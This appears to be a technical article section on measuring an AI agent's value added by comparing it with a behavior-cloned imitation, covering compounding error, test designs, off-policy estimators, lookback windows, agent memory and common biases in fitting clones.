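### Small differences in long tasks

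If a clone agrees with the agent on 95% of steps, and each step is an independent chance to differ, the clone will still leave the agent's path in most runs of a 50-step task. The probability that it matches the agent on every step is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

The effect of a bad choice by the clone depends on the task. The log contains only situations that the agent got into, so after a bad choice the clone may have no examples of the situation it is in. It is then more likely to choose badly again, which takes it further from anything in the log. This is called compounding error. A standard example is a self-driving car that drifts slowly off the road because the human driver it learned from never drifted and so never showed it how to steer back.

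Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let ε be the share of steps on which the clone differs from the agent in the agent's own situations, and let each step earn between 0 and 1. Then:

$$J(A)-J(C) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

The formula squares *T* because the clone has *T* chances to leave the path, and each departure can spoil up to *T* steps. With 50 steps and 95% agreement, the limit is 125, which is useless because the maximum score for the whole task is 50. At 99.9% agreement, the limit is 2.5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks do reach this limit, so no tighter formula can hold for all tasks.

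In many tasks, however, the losses from mistakes add up without compounding. For example, a wrong question may add one turn to a support agent's conversation, which then continues as before. Ross and colleagues show that the total loss is at most *uT*ε if the agent could always limit the loss from one wrong step to *u*. Here ε is the disagreement rate in the situations that the *clone* reaches, which the agent's log does not contain. Their remedy, called DAgger, is to run the clone, ask the agent what it would have done in each situation, add the answers to the data and refit the clone. This is easier with an AI agent than with a human expert because the agent can answer thousands of such questions, though each answer requires a model call.

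Foster and colleagues found that ordinary behavior cloning can also avoid the square. Suppose the engineer fits the clone by maximizing the probability of the logged actions, the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of the policies the engineer considers is the agent's own. If *R* is the most an episode can earn, *n* the number of logged episodes and |Π| the number of candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

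$$J(A)-J(C) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The limit on the agent's lead over its clone does not depend on the number of steps in an episode. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 logged episodes, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the lead is at most 14 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether an episode has 5 steps or 500. This requires the clone to apply much the same rule at every step, as most clones do. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitation's losses did not grow with the length of the task.

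These conditions rarely all hold for a simple clone of an LLM agent. LLM agents usually choose with some randomness. For random agents that can receive reward at every step, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of logged episodes needed can again grow with the square of the episode length. More basically, a small decision tree usually cannot represent the agent's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that compounding error then returns. Even when the engineer's candidates include a policy that behaves much like the agent over whole tasks, fitting one decision at a time can select a different policy whose errors grow with the length of the task.

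An agent may beat its clone over a long task because the clone is fragile, not because the agent has good judgment. Even if the agent follows a routine at every step and the clone reproduces nearly all of it, one wrong click at step 4 can leave the clone on a page it has never seen. The comparison is fair for an owner who wants to replace the agent with that clone, since the resulting loss is real, but it is misleading for an evaluator who wants to know whether fresh deliberation improves decisions.

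### Three test designs

The choice of test determines how much this fragility affects the measured difference. In a replay test, the evaluator shows the clone the situations in the agent's log and scores its choices without carrying them out. In a live test, the clone does the whole task. A single-decision takeover falls between the two. The agent runs the task, except that the clone makes one decision at a randomly chosen step.

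| Design | What it measures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Replay test | Agreement, plus results where someone can establish them for both actions | The log lacks the results of actions the agent did not take |
| Live test | The full value added | The clone's fragility counts in the agent's favor |
| Single-decision takeover | The value of the agent's choice at one step | The agent can repair the clone's mistake |

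The refund example was a replay test, and it worked because an auditor could establish the correct decision for every request. Market data can sometimes replace the auditor. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) studies agents that propose rules for ranking stocks. The next day's returns show how good a ranking was, whether or not the agent proposed it, so the log can supply results for choices the agent did not make, unless the trades are large enough to move prices. An LLM tested on old markets may have learned what happened in those years from its training data, in which case its lead over a clone could come from memory.

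In most other settings, the log records only what happened after the action the agent took. If the agent approved a refund, the log records what followed the approval, but not what staff would have found if they had reviewed it. When Vats replayed requests to finish, the log recorded whether each attempt had passed, but not whether asking the agent to verify its work would have changed the outcome.

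The gap is larger for sequences of actions, because one different action can make the rest of the log irrelevant. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly this happens. Two open language models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, repaired bugs in real software. Gonuguntla stopped their runs partway, rebuilt the state of the computer, and let the other model continue from there. For comparison, the original model also continued from the same point.

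After an early switch, only 3% of the later logged situations still matched the live run when the larger model took over, and 8% when the smaller one did. Even when the same model continued, only 27% matched for the small model and 74% for the large one. Some of the divergence is therefore noise, so every such test needs a control run in which nothing changes. Substituting a clone that usually agrees with the agent is a smaller change than switching models, so a clone's replay should stay valid for longer.

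Gonuguntla also checked whether logged results could predict the outcome of a switch. The predictions were right at least 97% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the live run was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those cases. With only five such cases, the evidence about outcomes is much weaker than the evidence that replayed situations become invalid.

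### Filling in the missing results

Off-policy evaluation is a set of methods for estimating one policy's results from another policy's log. The simplest is importance weighting. Suppose the agent approves a certain type of request 80% of the time and refers it 20% of the time, while the clone always refers it. Each logged referral then counts five times (1 divided by 0.2), and the approvals do not count. The weighted log stands in for a log of the clone. For a sequence, the weight of episode *i* is a product over its steps, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, set out:

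$$\hat J(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_C(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_A(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

*R* is the episode's result and *h* is the history before each action. The method requires the evaluator to know how probable each logged action was for the agent, which few logs record. Every action the clone might take must also be one the agent sometimes takes in the same situation. If the agent always approves a type of request that the clone would sometimes refer, the log has no such referrals to reweight, so their results can't be estimated from it.

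Episodes must also be short. If the clone gives each logged action 10% more probability than the agent does, an episode's weight after 50 steps is about 117, compared with about 0.005 if it gives each action 10% less. A handful of episodes can then determine the whole estimate. A deterministic clone gives zero weight to any episode in which it differs from the agent even once, so at 95% agreement per step, only about 8% of 50-step episodes would count.

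Gonuguntla adds that LLM agents act through free text, so the agent would almost never write exactly the same text as another model. Sorting the messages into a few kinds of action removes much of this problem, as long as messages of the same kind have the same effect.

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model $\hat q$ that predicts the result of each action in each situation. For single decisions:

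$$\hat J_{DR}(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi_C(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first part of the estimate is the predicted result of the clone's choice. The second part corrects it using the prediction errors for the actions the agent actually took. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the agent's probabilities are right. For trustworthy error bars, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls for fitting the model on one part of the log and applying it to another.

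The correction still needs examples of the agent taking the clone's action. Where there are none, the estimate depends entirely on the prediction. Liu and colleagues write that doubly robust methods ease the difficulties of long tasks but don't remove them. Their alternative is a learned simulator of the environment in which a new policy can act step by step, although its errors can also accumulate.

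A shop whose agent makes a single decision on each request can instead collect the missing data by randomizing. If it refers a random 2% of the requests that its agent would approve, it knows the exact probability of each action and learns what staff find when they review those requests. The reviews take some staff time. Randomizing is less attractive when a random action could do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

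### Letting the clone make one decision

A live test avoids these estimation problems. Vats's comparison of advisers was a live test, since each adviser's agent made its own attempts at the tasks. The model fees for all 315 attempts came to $59.46, so a live test in a sandbox (a computer set apart for testing) can be affordable. This doesn't show that a live test on real customers would be. In both settings, the results include all of the clone's compounding errors.

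Single-decision takeover limits these errors to one step. Kakade and Langford describe such a procedure for estimating what they call the policy advantage: run the existing policy, stop at a random step, substitute an action, and let the existing policy continue. With the agent as the existing policy, the average loss per takeover is:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;s_t\sim A}\Big[\,V^{A}_t(s_t) - Q^{A}_t(s_t,a^{C}_t)\,\Big]$$

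As the superscripts show, the agent continues after the decision, whereas in the lemma the clone did. Δ can understate the loss from using the clone alone, because the agent may recover from the clone's bad choices. Δ can also overstate that loss, because the agent may handle a situation poorly when its own choices would never have led there.

Kakade and Langford show that if the clone takes over a small random share of decisions, the loss is proportional to this average, Δ. Multiplying Δ by the number of steps extends the estimate to all decisions, assuming the effects add up. Suppose the clone agrees with the agent on 95% of decisions in a 50-step task, and each differing choice lowers the chance of success by 2 percentage points if the agent makes the later decisions. Handing the clone one random decision then lowers the chance of success by 0.1 points on average, and the estimate for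 all 50 is 5 points. If the same clone does 30 points worse than the agent in a live test, the other 25 points arise because the effects of its differing choices compound. Some of that may still reflect the agent's judgment, because recovering from unusual trouble can require it. But reporting only the 30 points would make the agent's advantage at each decision look much larger than it is.

An effect of 0.1 points is far too small to measure directly. The clone takes almost no compute to run, so the evaluator can have it choose at every step and start a takeover only where its choice differs from the agent's. The evaluator then measures the loss per disagreement and multiplies it by the disagreement rate. Even so, detecting a 2-point loss takes about 3,900 pairs of runs if the two runs end differently in a fifth of the pairs. Fewer runs can be enough when a single decision can determine whether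 a task succeeds.

Each takeover needs a comparison run from the same checkpoint in which the agent keeps its own choice. The original logged result is a poor substitute because it came from a single continuation, which may have been lucky or unlucky. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, runs each alternative action twice from a shared checkpoint and averages the two results before subtracting the action's cost.

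### Repeated runs and running costs

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often repeat each task with a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Repeats do not replace new tasks. With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each policy per task, the variance of the estimated value added is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_C}{m}\right)$$

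The first variance measures how much the true gap differs between tasks, and the other two measure chance variation between runs of the same task. Repeating a task reduces only the chance variation, so for a fixed total number of runs, the average gap is most precise with many tasks and one run each. Repeats are useful when tasks are limited, or when the evaluator also wants to estimate the noise floor, which is the disagreement that remains because the agent does not always make the same choice in the same situation.

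The error bar must be based on variation between tasks, because repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. Vats averaged the three attempts at each of 21 tasks, rather than counting all 63 attempts separately, and then drew 10,000 random samples of tasks to see how much the result varied. Vats also randomized the order in which the versions ran, so that a temporary slowdown at the model provider would not affect only one of them.

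A simulation can also give both policies the same random draws, as Qu and colleagues did for every system they compared. For a support agent, this would mean the same simulated customer reporting the same fault in the same mood. The two runs then differ less by chance, at least until the conversations diverge.

The evaluator subtracts running costs at the end, as in the refund example. In sequences, these costs have to be measured from complete runs, because many calls can add up to a large bill even when the price per call is low. A clone that gets stuck in a loop may cost a lot, while one that fails at the second step costs almost nothing but also achieves nothing. Subtracting each task's cost from its result before computing the error bar accounts for this connection between costs and results.

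A limit on steps or spending can also change the result. In one of Gonuguntla's experiments, the larger model ran out of its 50 steps before submitting a repair on 24 of 30 bugs, while the smaller model did so on 17. Gonuguntla suggests the larger model may have explored and checked more, though a single experiment of this size cannot establish that. An agent that deliberates at length could lose to its clone under a tight limit but beat it under a looser one. Vats set the limit at 60 steps after preliminary runs in which every successful attempt took 52 or fewer.

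## How far back the clone should look

An agent's measured value added also depends on the lookback window, the stretch of past decisions the engineer uses to fit the clone. If the window is too short, the clone has few decisions to learn from and copies accidents along with habits. If it is too long, the clone also copies habits the agent has since dropped. Either way, the clone is a worse imitation, and the agent usually looks better than it should.

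Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Inverse Contextual Bandits* that methods for fitting a policy almost always assume that behavior doesn't change. But doctors, for example, have changed how they allocate donated organs as they learned more about transplants. An AI agent can change much faster, because someone only has to edit its prompt.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a refund agent decides 100 requests a week of one particular type, such as damaged goods without a photo. It approves about half of them, and its probability of approval drifts by *d* each week. An engineer estimates next week's probability by averaging the agent's decisions over the last *n* weeks. The expected squared error is:

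$$\frac{0.0025}{n} + \left(\frac{d\,(n+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

The first term is sampling noise. One yes-or-no decision with probability 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, and averaging 100*n* of them divides this by 100*n*. The second term is staleness. The decisions in the window are on average (*n* + 1)/2 weeks older than the ones the clone has to predict, and the probability has moved by *d* in each of those weeks. Taking the square root gives the typical error, here in percentage points:

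| Window | Drift of 1 point a week (*d* = 0.01) | Drift of 0.1 points a week (*d* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 weeks | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 8 weeks | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 17 weeks | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| 26 weeks | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The best window is 3 weeks for the fast drift and about 17 for the slow one. With slow drift, the exact length hardly matters, since any window from 8 to 26 weeks gives an error within 0.3 points of the lowest. With fast drift, a 17-week window more than doubles the error. These errors matter most where the agent is almost equally likely to choose either action. If the clone always picks the more probable action, an error of 4 points can change its choice when the agent approves 52% of requests, but not when it approves 95%.

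Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives *n*²(*n* + 1) = 0.005/*d*², so for long windows the best length is roughly proportional to *d* to the power −2/3. If an agent's habits change ten times more slowly, the best window is about five times longer. Han, Huang and Wang (2024) derive the same power in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* for averages that drift by a limited amount per period.

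A simulation in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows the same pattern for a changing relationship in an economic model. Estimates from the last 40 observations were erratic, while estimates from the last 160 were smooth but lagged well behind the true changes. A window of 80 observations was the least bad of the three.

Behavior can also change suddenly. If the agent has behaved the same way for *K* weeks and very differently before that, the best window is *K* weeks. The engineer usually knows neither *K* nor *d*, but a method from Han and colleagues can choose the window without them. It compares the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones. Any difference too large for chance to explain counts as staleness, and the method picks the window with the smallest sum of staleness and noise.

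For example, suppose the agent approved 70% of 200 requests in the last two weeks, but only 50% of 1,000 requests in the last ten. With a margin of two standard errors for each average (6.5 and 3.2 points), chance could explain about 10 of the 20 points between them. The other 10 count against the ten-week window, for a total of about 13 points. The two-week window has only its 6.5 points of noise, so it wins. (Han and colleagues use more cautious margins.)

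A true window may not exist, and *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), a study of forecasting from large sets of variables, does not assume that one does. It proves that, with enough data, forecasts from the window its method chooses are about as accurate as those from the best window. In its simulations, choosing a window also reduced accuracy only slightly when nothing had changed and the full history would have been fine.

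### What counts as the agent's own past

An agent's policy depends on its model, prompt, tools, settings and memory. Changing any of these can change the agent's behavior, so decisions made before the change may in effect come from a different agent.

Claude Code, a coding agent, went through six such changes in under seven weeks in 2026, even for users who stayed on the same model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and restored it on April 7. On March 26 it began deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug, fixed on April 10, repeated the deletion on every later turn. From April 16 to April 20, the prompt included an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, which made the agent's code worse. A clone fitted to the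 agent's behavior from all of March and April would imitate a mixture of these versions.

The log alone may not reveal such changes. At first, Anthropic found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. An evaluator should record the full configuration with every decision, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Some agents also change their approach on a schedule. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, simulated a year of stock trading with 32 LLM agents. Every ten trading days, each agent reviewed its results and decided whether to trade on companies' finances or on patterns in prices and trading volume. A clone fitted to 60 days of such an agent's trades could average the two styles and match neither. The engineer can shorten the window or give the clone the agent's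 current style as an input, since that style is recorded before the agent trades.

An agent's old log can still be useful after its model is replaced. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied a game in which agents scored points by choosing the same letter as a partner. They took 240 histories from games played by Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave them to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did in 94.2%. In a task like this, nearly all the old decisions would still be good examples of what the new agent does.

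An engineer can check whether a new version of the agent still behaves like the old one by running it on a sample of old situations. If it matches the old version's choices about as often as the old version matched its own on repeated runs, the old choices can stay in the window. Otherwise, the new version's choices in those situations can replace them. Each replacement requires a model call, but the clone can then learn from current behavior without waiting weeks for new requests.

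### Agents that read their own decisions

Many agents keep a memory of earlier cases and look up similar ones before they act. This memory is different from the clone's lookback window, which the engineer uses to fit the clone. With a memory, each decision can change the agent's policy for the next one, even if nobody changes the model or the prompt.

The past work an agent stores can greatly affect its accuracy. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing code. Every version used the same model and started with the same 100 examples. The agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly when it stored nothing new, 13.0% when it stored all its own work, and 38.9% when it stored only work that matched the correct answer. The study also found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one,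 the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, including any mistakes.

A model can stick to an earlier answer merely because that answer is visible. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, about the latitudes of cities, then asked again after giving it advice. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice contained no information, the model never changed it. The log of such an agent would show great consistency, but some of that consistency would come from the agent's earlier answers being visible to it.

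Deleting a bad entry from memory may not restore the earlier behavior. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a mistaken rule can lead an agent to act wrongly, and how the agent then derives the same rule again from the record of those actions. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but cannot prove it. The date of a deletion is therefore a less reliable place to restart the window than the date of a new prompt.

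When an agent retrieves records from a memory, its clone should have access to the records the agent retrieved at the time of each decision, not to the memory as it stands today. In a live test, the agent and the clone each need their own copy of the memory, or the agent will start following the clone's decisions. The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent's memory may grow during the test. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou freeze it, which excludes anything the agent would have learned from the test cases.

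Running the same agent with an empty memory gives another useful baseline, which *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) uses to measure what a memory contributes. Suppose the refund agent gets 850 of 1,000 requests right with its memory and 800 without it, while its clone gets 845. The memory adds 50 correct decisions, but the agent beats its clone by only 5, so most of what the memory contributes is routine enough for a simple policy to reproduce. The 50 may overstate the memory's contribution if the agent's prompt relies on past cases and the agent performs badly without them.

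### Frozen and rolling clones

The engineer can use a frozen clone, fitted once to the agent's decisions up to a cutoff date, or a rolling clone, refitted to the most recent stretch of decisions as the agent makes new ones.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a month. It learns one new rule at the start of each of the first three months and nothing after that. Each rule produces 10 extra correct decisions a month, starting in the month the agent learns it. The engineer fits the frozen clone just before the first month, and refits the rolling clone every month on the previous month's decisions. We assume that one month of decisions is enough for the rolling clone to learn a new rule.

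| Month | Rules learned so far | Agent's lead over the frozen clone | Agent's lead over the rolling clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | 150 | 30 |

Both totals are correct. If the shop had replaced the agent with the frozen clone at the cutoff, it would have had 150 more mistakes over the six months, and it needs that figure to decide whether keeping the agent was worthwhile. But by month 4 the agent is only repeating rules it already has, as the comparison with the rolling clone shows. The total of 30 from that comparison measures the value of the agent's decisions in the months when they were new.

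The shop could not have saved money by running the rolling clone alone, because the clone learned the second and third rules from the agent's decisions. Until month 4, the shop had to keep paying for the agent to decide at least some of the requests. From then on it could stop, as long as no new kind of request turned up.

The length of the rolling window determines how long an idea counts as new. If the agent switches from always approving a type of request to always referring it, a clone that copies the most frequent choice will switch too once more than half of the requests of that type in its window came after the change. With a steady flow of requests and a 12-week window, that takes about six weeks. A short window can lose old habits that are still useful. An eight-week window in December contains nothing from the previous December, so the agent would get credit every year for the same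 Christmas routine.

A rolling clone also copies the agent's deterioration. If a new prompt makes the agent careless, the clone will soon be careless too, and the gap between them may stay close to zero. A frozen clone still follows the agent's earlier behavior, so the agent's lead over it shrinks or turns negative. This makes a frozen clone useful for detecting deterioration, although a change in the kinds of requests can also reduce the lead.

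### Hedge funds with fixed and rolling weights

A well-known study of hedge funds shows how much the choice can change a result. In *Can Hedge-Fund Returns Be Replicated?*, Hasanhodzic and Lo (2007) built an imitation of each of 1,610 funds from five broad investments: US stocks, bonds, the dollar, corporate credit and commodities. For each fund, they found the weights β under which a mixture of the five came closest to the fund's monthly returns *R*:

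$$R_t = \beta_1\,\text{stocks}_t + \beta_2\,\text{bonds}_t + \beta_3\,\text{dollar}_t + \beta_4\,\text{credit}_t + \beta_5\,\text{commodities}_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \sum_k \beta_k = 1$$

They then scaled the mixture up or down so that its returns varied about as much as the fund's. They did all this in two ways. The fixed-weight version used a fund's entire history to find one set of weights, and the rolling version found new weights every month from the previous 24 months.

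| Comparison | Funds' annual return | Clones' annual return | Funds' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fund, fixed weights | 13.29% | 13.27% | 0.02 points |
| Average fund, rolling weights | 11.15% | 8.42% | 2.73 points |
| All funds pooled, fixed weights | 14.76% | 20.44% | −5.68 points |
| All funds pooled, rolling weights | 13.71% | 12.69% | 1.02 points |

(The averages leave out funds that invest in other hedge funds. The pooled rows include them and treat all the funds, or all the clones, as one portfolio with equal shares.)

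The pooled clones beat the funds by almost six points a year with fixed weights but trailed them by one point with rolling weights. The one-point gap is small enough to be chance, given how much the returns varied from year to year.

The main problem with the fixed weights is hindsight. The weights for 1995 depend partly on returns from 2005, so no investor could have used them at the time. A frozen clone would be fitted only to returns from before a cutoff and tested on later ones, so the fixed weights don't qualify as one. The rolling weights avoid hindsight but are noisy because they are estimated from just 24 months of returns. Hasanhodzic and Lo consider hindsight and this noise the more likely explanation for most of the difference. The periods also differ, because the rolling version needs each fund's first 24 months for fitting. Without those months, the funds' own average return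 was about two points lower.

Both versions had an advantage over the funds because the funds' returns were net of fees and the clones paid no trading costs. The results varied greatly by type of fund. Rolling clones of emerging-market funds earned 5.17% a year, compared with 21.12% for the funds themselves, while rolling clones of managed futures funds earned 19.24%, compared with 11.84% for the funds.

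These clones differ more fundamentally from a clone of an AI agent because Hasanhodzic and Lo fitted them to the funds' returns, not to the managers' decisions. A clone can therefore match a fund's results without making any of the same trades. It can also match the returns quite closely while missing the decisions that matter. In their example, an imaginary manager always knows whether stocks or Treasury bills will do better next month. Stock returns alone explain 70% of the variation in this manager's returns, but $1 invested in 1926 would have grown to about $23 billion by the end of 2004 with the manager and to $429 with the clone.

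### Choosing a window in practice

The engineer should choose the window using data from before the test period. With a year of decisions, the engineer could use weeks 17 to 40 to choose the window and weeks 41 to 52 for the test. For each week from 17 to 40, the engineer fits clones to the previous 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks and checks how often each agrees with the agent that week. The engineer then picks the window with the highest average agreement, regardless of how good the clones' results are.

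*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses similar candidate windows. It sets a minimum length, because very short windows give unstable estimates, and spaces the longer windows further apart. Other studies set the window by convention. For example, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen trained on 20 quarters of fund managers' trades and tested on 8.

The evaluator then fixes the window, along with the clone's inputs and size, before scoring the test weeks. Hasanhodzic and Lo tried only a 24-month window, to limit overfitting. They chose that length as a compromise between following changes and having enough data.

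The window should restart when the agent is known to have changed. If the shop rewrites the prompt in week 44 and the chosen window is eight weeks, the clone for week 46 uses only weeks 44 and 45, and the window grows back to its full length by week 52. The engineer should report the first weeks after a change separately, since the agent may be ahead only because its clone has so little data. If the change passes the check on old situations, the engineer can keep the earlier decisions instead of restarting the window.

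The evaluator should also report value added for the other windows and mark the chosen one as the main result. If the agent leads the clone by 20 correct decisions with a four-week window, 18 with eight weeks and 23 with sixteen, the choice of window hardly matters. A lead of 5 with four weeks and 40 with sixteen suggests that the agent recently improved and that the clone fitted to the shorter window already reflects the improvement. If the lead is large only with the shortest window, two weeks of decisions were probably too few to fit a decent clone.

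## How a badly fitted clone distorts the result

A clone that memorizes the log it was fitted to, is too crude, or lacks information the agent could see usually makes the agent look better than it is. Leaked information makes the agent look redundant, and so does picking the clone that happened to score best on the test cases.

### Clones that are too weak

Suppose a refund agent approves 80% of requests of one type, and approval is the right decision for 80% of all requests of that type. Nothing in the requests predicts which ones the agent approves or which ones it should approve. A well-fitted clone approves every request of this type. A clone that memorizes finds the most similar logged request and copies the agent's decision.

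On the log, the memorizing clone agrees with the agent every time. On new requests it agrees only 68% of the time, no better than a placebo policy, while the well-fitted clone agrees 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 new requests, the agent and the memorizing clone each get about 680 right, and the well-fitted clone gets about 800 right. The agent's value added is therefore zero over the memorizing clone and −120 over the well-fitted one. Comparing the agent with the memorizing clone doesn't reveal the errors caused by the agent's inconsistency, because the clone is just as inconsistent.

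A large drop in agreement between the log and new cases is the usual sign of memorization, but it is a poor guide to how well a clone will carry out long tasks. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) cloned scripted robot arms and found that the clones succeeded far more often at the end of training than at the point where their fit to held-out data began to worsen, possibly because a clone that closely follows a logged run is less likely to drift into unfamiliar situations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, 2025) proposes that a popular type of robot clone works mostly as a lookup table. Even when shown pictures of cats and dogs, it produced a sequence of movements from its training data.

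For a live test, the clone's agreement with the agent in situations the clone itself reaches is a better guide. Park and Levine found that errors measured there tracked success more closely than errors on held-out data did. The engineer can measure this agreement by querying the agent in those situations, as in DAgger.

Missing inputs can do more damage than memorization. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, cloned policies that control simulated robots. The original policies knew how fast the robot's joints were moving, but the clones saw only the joints' positions. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the original policy earned a reward of 1,336 per run, and its lead depended heavily on the clone:

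| Clone | Clone's reward | Original policy's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sees current positions | −38 | 1,374 |
| Sees current and previous positions | 820 | 516 |
| Same inputs, with a correction for copying past actions | 1,250 | 86 |

Adding previous positions to the clone's inputs helped mostly because two successive positions reveal the speed. An evaluator who had tested only the clone that used current positions alone would have credited the original policy with a lead sixteen times as large as its lead over the best clone.

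Even the scale of the inputs can affect a clone's performance. Park and Levine multiplied some of a clone's inputs by 10 or by 0.1, which changes none of the information in them. The resulting clones fitted the data almost equally well but succeeded at very different rates, even with unlimited training data.

A clone that learns to write out the agent's reasoning may also end up imitating the agent's phrasing well but its choices badly. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, points out that the standard training formula gives every word fragment in a response the same weight. If a response has 200 fragments of reasoning and 5 that specify the action, the action gets 2.4% of the weight.

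### Leaked information

A clone should not see the agent's reasoning about the current case, because such reasoning usually contains the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimated how often people's written explanations reveal their answers, by giving a language model the explanation without the question and checking whether it could predict the answer. About 85% of explanations revealed the answer for a set of commonsense questions, and 97% did for a set about whether one sentence follows from another.

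An engineer can test a suspect column in the log by fitting a clone to that column alone. If a clone fitted to "case notes" predicts the agent's choice 99% of the time, someone probably wrote the notes after the decision. A legitimate column such as the refund amount can also predict the choice very well, so the engineer still needs to check when each value entered the log.

When the clone is a language model, abilities it did not learn from the log cause a less visible kind of leak. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, LLMs that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70%. These LLMs must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's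 mistakes without seeing any of its past outputs.

When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the LLMs could no longer rely on the names. The most successful "explanation" was then one that only revealed which category each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline and testing on extra cases where the original model was wrong.

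### The luckiest of twenty clones

If an evaluator scores many clones on the test cases and reports only the best, that clone's score partly reflects luck. The number of clones can be very large. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to neural networks that control simulated robots or play games.

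Suppose 20 clones each have an 80% chance of deciding any request correctly, and the test contains 100 requests. Each clone gets 80 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If their errors are independent, the best of them will on average get this many right:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 20}] = \sum_{k=0}^{99}\big(1 - F(k)^{20}\big) \approx 87.2$$

Here *F(k)* is the probability that a single clone gets at most *k* requests right. About seven of the winner's correct decisions are due to luck, and on 100 fresh requests it would get 80 right on average. If the agent gets 85% right, it is actually 5 points better than every clone but appears to trail the winner by 2. The shop might then replace an agent that adds value.

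With 100 clones, the false advantage rises to about 9 points. With 20 clones and 1,000 requests, it falls to a little over 2. It is also smaller when the clones tend to make the same mistakes, as clones fitted to the same log usually do. If the correlation between any two clones' scores is 0.75, the advantage is about half as large.

The remedy is to choose the clone on a separate set of cases and then score it once on the test set. This is necessary even if the clone is chosen for its agreement with the agent rather than for its results. If the agent is usually right, a clone that happens to match it on the test cases will also tend to be right on them.

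### Copying the previous action

Suppose an agent decides each day whether to hold shares or cash, and switches on 5 of 250 trading days. Its clone can see the previous day's decision and learns only to repeat it. In a replay test, the clone agrees with the agent on 245 days, or 98%, but misses every switch. It catches up a day later each time because it reads the agent's actual decision from the log. In a live test, the clone sees only its own past decisions, so it never switches.

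This is the copycat problem, and it can distort value added in both directions. In the replay test, the agent looks almost redundant because its results differ from the clone's on only five days. In the live test, the agent gets credit for everything its switches gained, even if a rule such as "sell after a 10% fall" would have reproduced every switch. The evaluator should therefore report agreement separately for the days when the agent changed course, which here is 0 out of 5.

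de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied the more general problem of a clone that mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. They give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, but on the road it won't brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off.

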